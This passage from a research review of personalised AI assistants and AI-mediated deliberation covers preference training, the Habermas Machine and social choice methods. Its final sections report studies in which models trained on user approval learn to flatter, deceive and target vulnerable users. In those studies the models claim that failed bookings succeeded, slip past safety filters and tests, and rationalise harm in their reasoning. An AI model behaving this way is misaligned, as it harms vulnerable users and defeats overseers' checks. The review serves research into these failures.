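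Each participant compared these two models with the original, Llama 3.1 8B, and with a Llama model that had no further training but was given a description of the participant in its input. The description covered the participant's demographics and, in some cases, also summarised their earlier conversations and preferences. Participants talked to all four models side by side without knowing which was which. They did this four times, once each about a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial issue and their emotional wellbeing.

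| Model | Favourite after first reply | Rating compared with the original (0–100 scale) | Weekly price people would pay, compared with the original | Average length of first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the person's choices | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 | 355 characters |
| Trained on pooled choices | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 | 355 |
| Original | 22.0% | – | – | 306 |
| Untrained, with a description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 | 262 |

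Training on preferences helped, but most of the benefit came from other people's preferences. The personal model scored only 1.5 points out of 100 higher than the pooled one, and participants' rankings after full conversations showed no clear difference between the two.

One possible reason is that people's tastes overlap enough that the pooled model was already right for most of them. Another is that 46 ratings provide too little information about a person. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that the pooled model may adapt to people through the subjects they ask about. Outdated ratings are a less likely explanation, because 92% of participants agreed that the preferences they had written down in 2023 still applied.

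The poor result for descriptions is weak evidence about today's commercial assistants, which use much stronger models. The models that used descriptions also wrote the shortest replies, and every extra 100 characters in the first reply multiplied a model's odds of being the favourite by 1.57. When the researchers adjusted for length, the disadvantage of descriptions mostly disappeared, but the personal model kept a lead over the original.

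### Flattery came with the training

An AI grader scored both trained models as more sycophantic than the untrained ones, by 0.5 points on a ten-point scale. It also scored them 0.63 points higher for behaving like a friend rather than a tool, and 0.46 points higher for giving specific answers. For answers of equal length, each additional point of specificity was associated with a 4.9-point increase in people's ratings, compared with 2.3 points for sycophancy and 1.1 for friend-like behaviour.

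Multiplying these figures gives a rough estimate that greater specificity accounts for about 2.2 points of the increase in ratings, and flattery and friendliness together for about 1.8. If the associations are causal, nearly half of the improvement from these three traits came from behaviour that may not be good for people. That behaviour didn't depend on personal data, since the pooled model had learned it too.

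Participants also found it more acceptable for an assistant to ask about them than to infer things about them. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated methods that ask for their preferences or ratings at 74 on average, compared with 53 for methods that infer things from their chats, demographics or psychology. GUM's silent watching is closer to the methods they found less acceptable.

### Simulated users got the ranking right and the people wrong

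Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant from their demographics and self-described values and preferences. When the simulated users held their own conversations, they ranked the four models in the same order as the real participants, but they swapped the top two when judging the real participants' transcripts.

They were much worse at predicting individuals. After holding their own conversations, they picked the same favourite as the real person 32% of the time, about as often as if they had always picked the personal model. When they were given the real transcripts, they matched the person's choice 40% of the time. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

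The simulated users also had a strong bias towards whichever model came first. They ranked the first model best in 45% of their own conversations and the last model best in only 7%. For real people, the figures were 24% and 29%. A developer who didn't shuffle the order could easily mistake this bias for a preference for the first model.

The most worrying difference for training assistants on simulated people is in how flattery develops. In real conversations, when either side became more sycophantic, the other tended to follow. With simulated users, the assistant became less sycophantic after the user became more so. Tests on these simulated users would therefore miss a feedback loop that occurs with real ones. Newer simulators such as HumanLM might do better, but Kirk and colleagues didn't test them.

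### Five days of relationship advice

PRISM-X measured what people liked in a single session averaging 52 minutes. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15–20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Topics included setting boundaries, past hurts and planning a difficult conversation.

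The researchers randomly assigned participants to three versions of the chatbot. One knew nothing about them and forgot each conversation. Another received a summary of the previous days' conversations. The third received a summary of a long survey about the participant's personality, values, politics, goals and life events. Participants rated both personalised versions as considerably more tailored to them than the first.

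Personalisation made surprisingly little difference to how participants felt about the chatbot. The study didn't measure satisfaction as such, but as the days went by, participants found the chatbot more useful and competent and felt closer to it, at the same rate with all three versions. Personalisation also had no detectable effect on how creepy they found it or how much they regretted sharing information.

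To test reliance on the AI, the researchers asked participants for new uses for a household object and had the AI suggest some impossible ones. Participants who had used a personalised chatbot accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than other participants did. Those who had used the version with memory accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons and could be due to chance.

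Participants in all groups reported equally intimate conversations, but the number of personal details in their messages rose faster with the memory version than with the unpersonalised one. Over the whole study, the averages were 3.3 and 3.0 details respectively, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. If the effect is real, people may disclose more to an assistant with a memory without realising it.

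After the first day, participants with personalised chatbots were less inclined to take the advice than those with the unpersonalised one. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know you too soon may feel intrusive. This can't explain the result for the memory version, which had no memories yet on the first day. Both personalised versions had instructions to tailor their answers, and these may have made the advice worse or odder. The gap for the survey version had roughly halved by the fifth day.

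By the end, participants also found it more acceptable to seek advice, care and friendship from chatbots, and especially to share intimate information with them. Those who used the personalised versions became somewhat less accepting of seeking advice from chatbots than those who used the plain one. Participants also felt more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends or experts. The survey group was more comfortable asking experts than the unpersonalised group was.

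These results come from a fairly careful form of personalisation. The researchers told the chatbots to use only relevant facts and not to speculate about the user. After a two-day pilot in which the model sometimes escalated emotions, they added an instruction not to do so. An assistant without such instructions, or one used for a year, might affect people differently.

### Irrelevant facts, missing options and agreement

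Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, studied the models' answers instead of people's reactions. They gave 13 models questions with and without a user profile of ten attributes, including age, job, health and mood. They scored whether the model left out irrelevant personal facts, what share of the options useful to that person it mentioned, and how well it resisted sycophancy. Each cell gives the score without the profile, then with it, and higher is better in every column.

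| Model | Leaving out irrelevant facts | Useful options mentioned | Resisting sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100 → 97 | 87 → 47 | 100 → 65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 → 86 | 87 → 34 | 76 → 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 → 27 | 86 → 40 | 49 → 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 → 11 | 71 → 37 | 55 → 1 |

The researchers deliberately chose questions that a model could answer without knowing anything about the user, so a profile could do little to improve the answers and could easily make them worse. The sycophancy score also counts movement from a general answer towards the user's preferences, which some users would consider helpful. But the profile also lowered accuracy on ordinary mathematics and knowledge questions by up to 4.3 points.

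Leaving out options is harder to defend, because the score counts only missing options that were judged useful to the particular user. The options the models left out varied with the user's gender, age and physical health. For example, an assistant might suggest only quiet holidays when someone with a chronic illness asks where to go. Users are unlikely to complain, since they never see what the assistant omitted.

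The researchers also tried making the model consider whether it needed the personal information before it answered. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had both a profile and stored memories, this step raised its score for leaving out irrelevant facts from 16 to 91. Its score for useful options rose only from 31 to 39, far below the 83 it scored with no personal information. A model can apparently stop mentioning a fact about the user while the fact still influences what it recommends.

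### When the assistant changes what the person wants

The case for personal models assumes that people have preferences for the system to discover. But an assistant may earn more reward by changing what someone wants, as with the man who could be talked out of his marathon. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out this objection mathematically. They let the reward depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which the AI system's actions can change:

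total reward = R_θ₀(a₀) + R_θ₁(a₁) + R_θ₂(a₂) + …

Here a₀ is the system's first action, which the person judges in their initial state θ₀, and so on for later steps. In one of the paper's examples, the system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob hates them at first, so the first exposure earns a reward of −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who is grateful for the change, and every later exposure earns +100. The total over ten steps is 800. A system that maximises this reward will convert Bob.

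Judging everything by the person's original preferences would protect Bob, but it doesn't allow for people changing their minds, and neither does fixing a simulated person's goal at the start. Charlie, another of the paper's examples, initially approves of his own unhealthy ways of thinking, so under this rule his therapy chatbot would keep encouraging them. Gârbacea similarly worries that personalised assistants may make people so comfortable with their current values that they never consider others.

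Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what the system should aim for and found flaws in all of them. Some rewarded undesirable influence, and others were so cautious that the best action was often to do nothing. The mathematics alone can't settle which influence is acceptable. If Bob hated physiotherapy at first and later valued it, the numbers could be identical to those in a case of undesirable influence, but most people would want the system to keep encouraging him.

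The person's own view of being changed might distinguish these cases. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, separate permissible change from manipulation and stress the role of such "meta-preferences". *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that people often consent to having their tastes changed, so preventing all influence would be a mistake. Someone who asks for help to enjoy classical music, for example, wants their tastes to change.

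Even explicit consent can be hard to apply. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order her some. Both instructions are clear, but they conflict. A system could also influence her meta-preferences, for example by gradually persuading her that people who make rules for themselves are uptight.

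Gârbacea replies that pooled training also shapes people, by pushing everyone towards the majority's norms. This is a fair point, but personalised influence is harder to detect. Researchers can find out whether an assistant nudges millions of people in the same direction by asking it the same questions themselves, but if it nudges each person differently, they would need to see many individual users' conversations.

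There is little direct evidence that assistants change what people want. The stable preferences in PRISM-X are some evidence against rapid change, though they concern how an AI should behave, not people's wider goals. Participants in *Tailored to you* grew more accepting of intimate chats, which suggests that preferences can change. But every participant used a chatbot, so the study can't separate the chatbot's influence from the effect of answering the same questions twice. A better experiment would include people who don't use assistants, but they are becoming hard to find. Among returning PRISM participants, the share who had never used one fell from 19.4% in 2023 to 2.1% in 2025.

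## Finding statements a divided group accepts: the Habermas Machine

A personalised assistant can give every user a different answer, but a committee or a citizens' assembly usually has to agree on one text. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind system that drafts such texts. It is called the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the German theorist who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. The system chooses a draft by predicting how each member would rank the alternatives, so it holds a small user model of every member, based on a paragraph the member wrote for this purpose.

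### From private opinions to a group statement

Groups of up to five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without speaking to each other. Each member spent five minutes writing a private opinion, averaging 65 words, and a language model then drafted 16 candidate statements for the group. The team had trained this model, a version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, on statements that earlier groups had rated highly.

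A second, much smaller model, the personalised reward model, used a member's opinion to predict how strongly that member would agree with a draft. The team had trained it on earlier participants' rankings, using the Bradley–Terry formula. Unlike a pooled reward model, it scored each draft separately for each member. The software turned these scores into a predicted ranking for each member, then used a voting rule to combine the rankings and pick a winner.

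The software ran this procedure several times and showed the members the winning draft from each run. They ranked these drafts themselves, and the same voting rule picked the group's choice. Each member then criticised that statement in private. The system drafted revised statements in response, and the members ranked those too. They then chose between the best initial statement and the best revised one. The round took about 15 minutes.

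Every statement shown to the members had therefore already won a simulated election. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later review by some of the same researchers, this election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people endorsed.

### How one misread member can change the winner

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares the drafts two at a time. Suppose a group has seven members and three drafts. Three members rank the drafts A > B > C, two rank them B > C > A, and two rank them C > A > B. Suppose also that the reward model wrongly predicts that one of the first three members ranks them B > C > A. The table shows the votes for and against the draft named first in each pair.

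| Comparison | Correct rankings | One member misread |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 5–2 | 4–3 |
| B against C | 5–2 | 5–2 |
| C against A | 4–3 | 5–2 |

In both columns, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no draft beats all the others. The Schulze method resolves such a circle by looking at paths, which are chains of winning comparisons from one draft to another. A path is only as strong as its weakest link:

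strength of a path = smallest number of winning votes on any link

With the correct rankings, for example, B reaches A through C. The links have 5 and 4 votes, so the path has a strength of 4. The strongest paths are:

| Path | Correct rankings | One member misread |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 5 | 4 |
| B to A (through C) | 4 | 5 |
| A to C (through B) | 5 | 4 |
| C to A | 4 | 5 |
| B to C | 5 | 5 |
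| C to B (through A) | 4 | 4 |

One draft ranks above another if its strongest path to the other is stronger than the strongest path back. With the correct rankings, A's paths to B and C have a strength of 5 and the paths back have a strength of 4, so A wins. After the misreading, B's paths to A and C are stronger than the paths back, so B wins even though five of the seven members prefer A to B. The two members who put C first get the draft they like least.

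I chose numbers close enough for one error to matter.

If one draft beats every other in direct comparisons, the Schulze method always picks it, and a single mistake is less likely to change the result. The members' own ranking also limits the effect of a mistake because they can reject B, but they can't vote for A if the simulated election has already removed it.

Machine-written drafts are often near-copies of each other, which can split the vote if people vote only for their first choice. Suppose four of seven members favour a compromise that comes in two wordings, and three favour a rival text. The compromise's supporters might split 2–2, and the rival would win with three votes. The Schulze method also prevents this kind of vote-splitting.

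In their review, Tessler and colleagues warn that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. They suggest letting group members see and correct the predictions, and asking them further questions when the model is unsure.

### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as the mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters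 found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

This is a modest advantage over amateurs, who also had no chance to revise their statements after criticism. The machine had a larger advantage in speed, taking seconds where the humans took several minutes. Criticism improved the machine's statements. Group members preferred the revised versions to the initial ones 64–68% of the time.

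The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. A group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. Across three sets of groups, the score rose by about eight points on average after the process. In a group of five that starts at three to two, one person changing sides adds 40 points, so the average rise equals one such switch in every five discussions. In the first set, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In a separate experiment, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without any group statement, and their agreement didn't change.

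Although the system was built to win votes, its statements still reflected minority opinions. The researchers used numerical representations of the text to place each opinion and statement on a scale from disagreement to agreement, then estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in the statements. Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 after the criticisms. People's views nevertheless moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

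The team also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people whom the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit organisation, had recruited to match the UK population. They met for three weekly sessions of an hour and considered nine questions. On five of these, opinion shifted in a consistent direction across the groups:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
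| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The statistical evidence is good for the first two and weaker for the other three. Views on Brexit didn't move at all.

### Agreement or good writing

On asylum, a minority position gained a narrow majority within a one-hour session, although the assembly had no expert testimony or fact-finding stage. Some of the shift may be reasonable, since hearing what other people think can be a good reason to reconsider. But the system searches for wording that people will endorse, so it may also over-persuade them.

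Tessler and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that groups that saw more statements leaning towards one side were not detectably more likely to move to that side. The estimate for the assembly was in that direction, but it was too imprecise to rule out a real effect. The test also measured only which side a statement leaned towards, so it could have missed persuasion by balanced statements. In an exploratory analysis, views converged in a similar way when a human mediator's statement won, so the effect may come from mediation in general rather than from the machine in particular.

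In 60% of rounds, participants said their view hadn't changed. Yet in two-thirds of rounds, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. Perhaps the machine put their view into better words, or perhaps their view had changed without their noticing. An experiment that gave some groups the winning statement and others the same content in plainer prose would help separate these explanations.

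### Members who misreport their views

The system relies on people writing what they think. In the seven-member example, A wins, but two members rank the drafts B > C > A and so get their last choice. Suppose both write as though C were their favourite, and the model predicts C > B > A for them. C then beats both A and B by 4–3 and wins outright, which gives the two members their second choice instead of their last. If only one of them does this, A and C tie.

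To plan this, they would need to know roughly how the others will vote, which is difficult among strangers because opinions are private. It would be easier on a school board whose members have argued with each other for years. The experiments had no political stakes, so participants had little reason to try. In their review, Tessler and colleagues accept that people might learn to manipulate the system through repeated use. Members can also attack the software by planting text in their opinions that skews the statement, though *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that safeguards substantially reduce this.

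Some ways of combining preferences resist exaggeration. Suppose five people want to spend 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 thousand pounds on a bus service. The average and the median are both 30. If the person who wants 40 claims to want 100, the average rises to 42 but the median stays at 30. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses medians to train a model on several people's preferences. It proves that honesty is each person's best strategy if they can state their preferences directly to the algorithm. The proof no longer holds when the algorithm has to estimate preferences, because estimation errors can let someone benefit from a false report. The Habermas Machine also has to estimate preferences, since it works from a paragraph of prose.

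### Who controls the drafts

A fair vote can choose only among the drafts on offer. If all 16 drafts favour a later retirement age, no voting rule can pick one that favours an earlier age. An operator could arrange this deliberately, or an unnoticed bias in the model could cause it.

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models social media posts and arguments that people had written on contested topics, and told the models to preserve the author's voice and meaning. The models still shifted the opinions in consistent directions, for example towards gun control and against atheism. In a separate test on X, explanations by the chatbot Grok supported anti-abortion posts more often than posts in favour of abortion rights. The researchers traced this bias to one guideline in X's instructions to the model, so an operator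 may be able to tilt what users read with one line of text.

DeepMind's version shows little sign of such a tilt. On the scale from disagreement to agreement, 96% of its statements fell between the opinions of the group's members, and minority opinions had proportionate weight in the initial statements. Members could also object in their criticisms. But when a group includes people at both extremes, almost any position lies between them, so an operator could tilt the statements considerably and still stay within that range. Another operator's version would need to be checked separately.

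There is evidence that an AI system can steer a group without anyone objecting. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind team had 879 people discuss, in groups of three, how to divide real donations among charities.

The total was $7,200, and each discussion lasted five minutes. AI facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, but they shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred having a facilitator, mostly because it made the discussion feel more inclusive, although participation remained as unequal as before. They also reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where the facilitator influenced the outcome.

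The analysis of charity shares was exploratory, so the largest shift may partly reflect chance. Groups that reached agreement also had more say over the final donations, which gave even unassisted groups a reason to agree and left the facilitators less to add. The finding about trust is more worrying because it suggests that no one could detect a tilt from participants' satisfaction.

### Statements that settle nothing

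Suppose a town is divided over closing its high street to cars. Almost everyone could sign a statement that "the street should work for residents and shops alike", but the council would be no closer to a decision and might later count opponents of the closure as supporters.

Several critics think the machine's aim is wrong. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas treated consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discourse, never as the goal of deliberation. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the machine gives humans a secondary role. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, argue more broadly against treating democratic problems as ones for AI to solve.

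Tessler and colleagues reply in their review that common ground needn't mean full agreement. A statement can record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and so set the agenda for a vote or a negotiation. People may also accept a result because the process was fair. This is a good answer if the statements do record the disagreements. But selecting statements for endorsement doesn't particularly favor ones that do, and Tessler and colleagues concede that with large groups the system might produce short, bland statements.

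A later project found some evidence of this problem. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of absent users. The agents write candidate statements and rank them, and the Schulze method picks the winner. The researchers compared this method with nine others on ten deliberations, using two language models as judges. Both judges rated its statements as the most representative of the agents' views, but gave them only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on, where 2 means a direction without specifics. A single model instructed to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9.

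It is less clear how much this specificity reduces representation. One judge preferred the specific statement to a standard one for only 26% of the agents, while the other preferred it for 87%. No people took part in the judging.

### Several statements instead of one

A group can avoid a vague compromise by adopting more than one statement. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method that produces a short list of statements, each representing an equal share of the population.

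Suppose the method must produce five statements for 100 people, one for every 20. It asks a language model for a statement that 20 of them would all rate highly, aiming for the one whose twentieth-highest rating is as high as possible. It assigns that statement to the 20 people who like it most, sets them aside, and repeats the search with the remaining 80. In a separate type of request, the model predicts how well a given statement would suit a given person, much as the Habermas Machine's reward model does.

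The researchers proved that the resulting list satisfies a condition called balanced justified representation. With n people and k statements, no group of at least n/k people can have a legitimate complaint of the following kind:

every member rates some other statement at θ or higher, and rates their assigned statement below θ

Here θ is any level of satisfaction. In the example, if 20 people share a distinctive view that one statement could express well, the method can't leave all of them with worse statements, though it may leave some of them with worse ones. The proof also assumes that the language model writes the best possible statements and predicts ratings perfectly, so in practice the guarantee weakens as the model falls short of this.

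Fish and colleagues used the abortion views of 100 Americans to produce five statements, then tested them on a new representative sample of 100. In the new sample, 84 people said the statement matched to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than well represented. This is an impressive result on such a divisive subject, although five statements give people a better chance of a good fit than one does. The statements describe the disagreement accurately but don't resolve it, so a legislature would still have to choose a policy.

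A successor with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), sets a word budget and instructs the model to write one clear stance for each like-minded group, without listing other viewpoints. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) keeps the single statement, but treats each word fragment as a decision and searches for the text that makes the least satisfied member as satisfied as possible. This protects a lone dissenter better than a majority vote would, but gives that person a strong reason to exaggerate their dissatisfaction.

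### Helping people deliberate or doing it for them

Other researchers leave the drafting to people. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups, Revel (2026) had a chatbot help people think through their own views before a discussion, without pushing them in any direction. Their discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a standard index of quality than those of groups that hadn't reflected beforehand, and the benefit was greatest in groups that disagreed. The discussions also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than those of people who had reflected without AI. *Agora* (2026) uses AI personas to teach people how to find consensus themselves. These approaches give the AI system less control over the final wording, though a chatbot that coaches people privately could still influence them.

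Habermolt's agents interview users, keep a written memory of their views and then join debates without them. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions that agents had written on their own began with the same phrase, even though nearly all the agents had substantial memories of different people. Opinions varied more when the agent had interviewed its user about the topic, but there were only 33 such opinions. The agents' opinions may come from the underlying model instead of the user.

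Users can correct anything their agent has written, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents revised one. The others may have been satisfied with what their agent wrote, or may never have read it. The Habermas Machine's process can't finish until every member has read and ranked the statements.

Simulated groups are also a poor substitute for real ones in testing. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that language models replaying human groups' discussions reached full consensus more often than the people had. This adds to the doubts about training Ampersand on simulated people.

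Governments have begun to try online deliberation. The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025) reports that a Stanford laboratory launched its platform, DELiberationIO, with the city of Washington and planned a further pilot that October. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI. The disputes over drafts and misreporting suggest that governing it would require letting someone independent of the operator inspect the instructions, the rejected drafts and the predicted votes.

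### Predicting employees instead of consulting them

Goldberg and Wang, at Stanford, plan to build a "large coordination model" that would help groups coordinate without asking their members anything. It would predict workplace events from calendars, e-mails and shared documents. For example, after a draft, three rounds of comments and a cancelled meeting, it might predict a missed deadline. McDowell (2026) reported in August, in *AI Could Uncover the Hidden Ways People Work Together*, that Wang got the idea while reading about the use of language-model technology to study how one disease tends to follow another. Wang hopes to use the model to anticipate bottlenecks and to build a virtual copy of an organisation, in which researchers could test a new structure before anyone adopts it. Goldberg thinks such tools could also identify people in different departments who need to work together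 but are kept apart by the official hierarchy. The project won its funding against more than 200 other teams but has no findings yet.

The virtual copy would be harder to build than the forecasts. A model can learn that teams with many extra meetings tend to miss deadlines, yet not learn why. If the meetings are a response to trouble, cancelling them could make matters worse. To predict the effect of a reorganisation, the model would need to learn from cases where somebody changed something, preferably at random.

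The project also differs from the Habermas Machine in what the people involved know and control. Participants in the DeepMind experiments consented, wrote their opinions for the system to use, and could reject what it drafted. Employees write e-mails to get their work done, and McDowell's article doesn't mention asking for their consent or letting them challenge a prediction. The risk to employees would grow if an employer applied the finished model to its own staff. A forecast that a team will fail could lead a manager to move people and money elsewhere, and the team might then fail as a result.

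## Assistants that single out vulnerable users: training on approval and instructions from operators

An assistant may end up exploiting people's weaknesses in two ways. Developers may train it to earn users' approval, and it may learn to give some users harmful answers because they approve of them, even though nobody asked it to. Or the operator may tell it to sell something, and it may use what a customer has revealed to pressure them into buying. The anxious job applicant, who could give an assistant either praise or a sale, might be exploited in both ways. Researchers have produced both behaviours in real language models, although the users were mostly simulated.

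### Training on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models to earn high ratings from simulated users. The models mostly exploited weaknesses that the users already had, whereas Bob, in the other paper Carroll co-wrote, became a convert to conspiracy theories.

The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. It took part in four kinds of conversation:

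| Conversation | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat about a problem such as drinking, gambling or theft | Support for giving in to it | Encourage the user, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a flight, hotel, restaurant or event with a tool that always fails | Not hearing about the failure | Claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
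| Advice on trying something harmful for the first time | Trying it, since the simulated user then had a good time | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

In one therapy chat, a pharmacist addicted to the lottery was thinking of selling medication from her pharmacy to buy more tickets. The trained model called the plan "clever" and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice.

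To train the model, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 128,000 opening situations. In each round, the model replied to a sample of them, and another language model, playing the user, rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad. They then adjusted the model's weights to make the good replies more probable and the bad ones less probable, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. This method, KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), trains a model on single answers marked good or bad, without side-by-side comparisons, so it suits the data companies get from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

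Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, including in three of Google's Gemma models, the largest with 27 billion weights. The researchers acknowledge that some of the set-up is unrealistic. Booking tools always fail, and users who take up smoking reliably give their chatbot better ratings afterwards. The experiments show that training on approval can produce harmful behaviour, but not how often this would happen in a real product.

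### Why 2% of users can be enough

In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Real people who discuss a drinking problem often want help to stop, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy chats with a mixture of users. "Gameable" users rated harmful encouragement highly, and the others preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and treat everyone else properly.

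Some invented ratings show why this pays. They assume that the model can tell the two groups apart.

| What the assistant does | Rating from a gameable user | Rating from another user | Average when 2% are gameable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 4 | 8 | 7.92 |
| Encourages everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encourages only gameable users | 9 | 8 | **8.02** |

Encouraging everyone would sharply lower the assistant's ratings, so training quickly removes it. But an assistant that encourages only the gameable users gets slightly higher ratings than an honest one, and nothing in the ratings penalises this.

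The assistant also has to recognise gameable users. With these numbers, it gains 5 points by encouraging a gameable user and loses 6 by encouraging anyone else, so encouragement raises its expected score only if the user is more than about 55% likely (6 ÷ 11) to be gameable. If half of all users are gameable, a sign that is slightly more common among them is enough. If only 2% are, the sign must be about 59 times as common among gameable users as among others, by Bayes' rule.

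In the experiment where 2% of users were gameable, the model received notes about each user, which described the gameable ones as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. In a follow-up without notes, half of the users were gameable and both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by continuing the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. Williams and colleagues expect these rates to depend on how many users are gameable. The 2% result is therefore most convincing for people whose vulnerability is easy to see, perhaps because it is recorded in an assistant's memory.

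A model can also learn to pick out users by a trait that isn't a weakness. In another follow-up, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target the users who liked red faster than it had learned to target people described as gullible. The researchers suggest that calling someone gullible may make a safety-trained model more careful at first. Deleting every mention of distress from users' profiles may not reliably protect them, since the model could instead use any detail that correlates with easy approval.

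This kind of targeting is a particular danger of training on users' ratings. Developers have traditionally paid people to judge answers, and the model usually has no information about the person judging. It can learn tricks that work on the average judge. When the user who asks the question also rates the answer, the model can use anything they have revealed about themselves to earn a good rating.

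The model's written reasoning was not much help in detecting the problem. When the researchers let a trained model reason privately before answering, it nearly always justified its harmful answers as good for the user, and it was sometimes openly willing to deceive people, supposedly for their own benefit. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" and caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at an answer.

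### Safeguards that taught subtler behaviour

Williams and colleagues tried two main safeguards. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training. Even when this made up as much as 75% of the data, it reduced the harm in the therapy chats only a little. But it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the safeguard had worked.

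For the second safeguard, GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and removed harmful ones before the model could learn from them. The researchers tried a general instruction, a list of principles, and a five-point harm score with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the rejected answers as bad examples instead of discarding them. These filters often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best.

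They failed for different reasons. In the therapy chats and political questions, the filter caught much of the obviously harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline cases that got through. In the booking conversations, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The filter often missed this, even though the error was in the text it checked and its instructions were to look for assistants that hid errors. Users might never suspect that the remark about the weather was meant to put them off, whereas they would soon discover that a ticket didn't exist.

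Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training, including when 2% of users were gameable. These tests rarely include the cue that triggers the behaviour, so an outside tester could easily miss the problem.

The conversations lasted only one or two turns. The researchers tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, but the training became unstable and the harm didn't increase much. That result is weak evidence about the simulated months that humans& uses to train Ampersand, since a better training method might work for long conversations.

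### The same training made larger models safer or more harmful

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, reused the therapy, advice and political conversations with 11 chat models of between 0.5 and 14 billion weights. They added non-gameable users to the two sets that had none, so that half of the users in every set were gameable. GPT-4.1-mini scored how strongly each answer encouraged harmful behaviour or echoed the user's politics, and the researchers calculated

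harm gap = average score with gameable users − average score with other users

A model that treats everyone equally badly has a gap of zero, so the gap measures targeting in particular.

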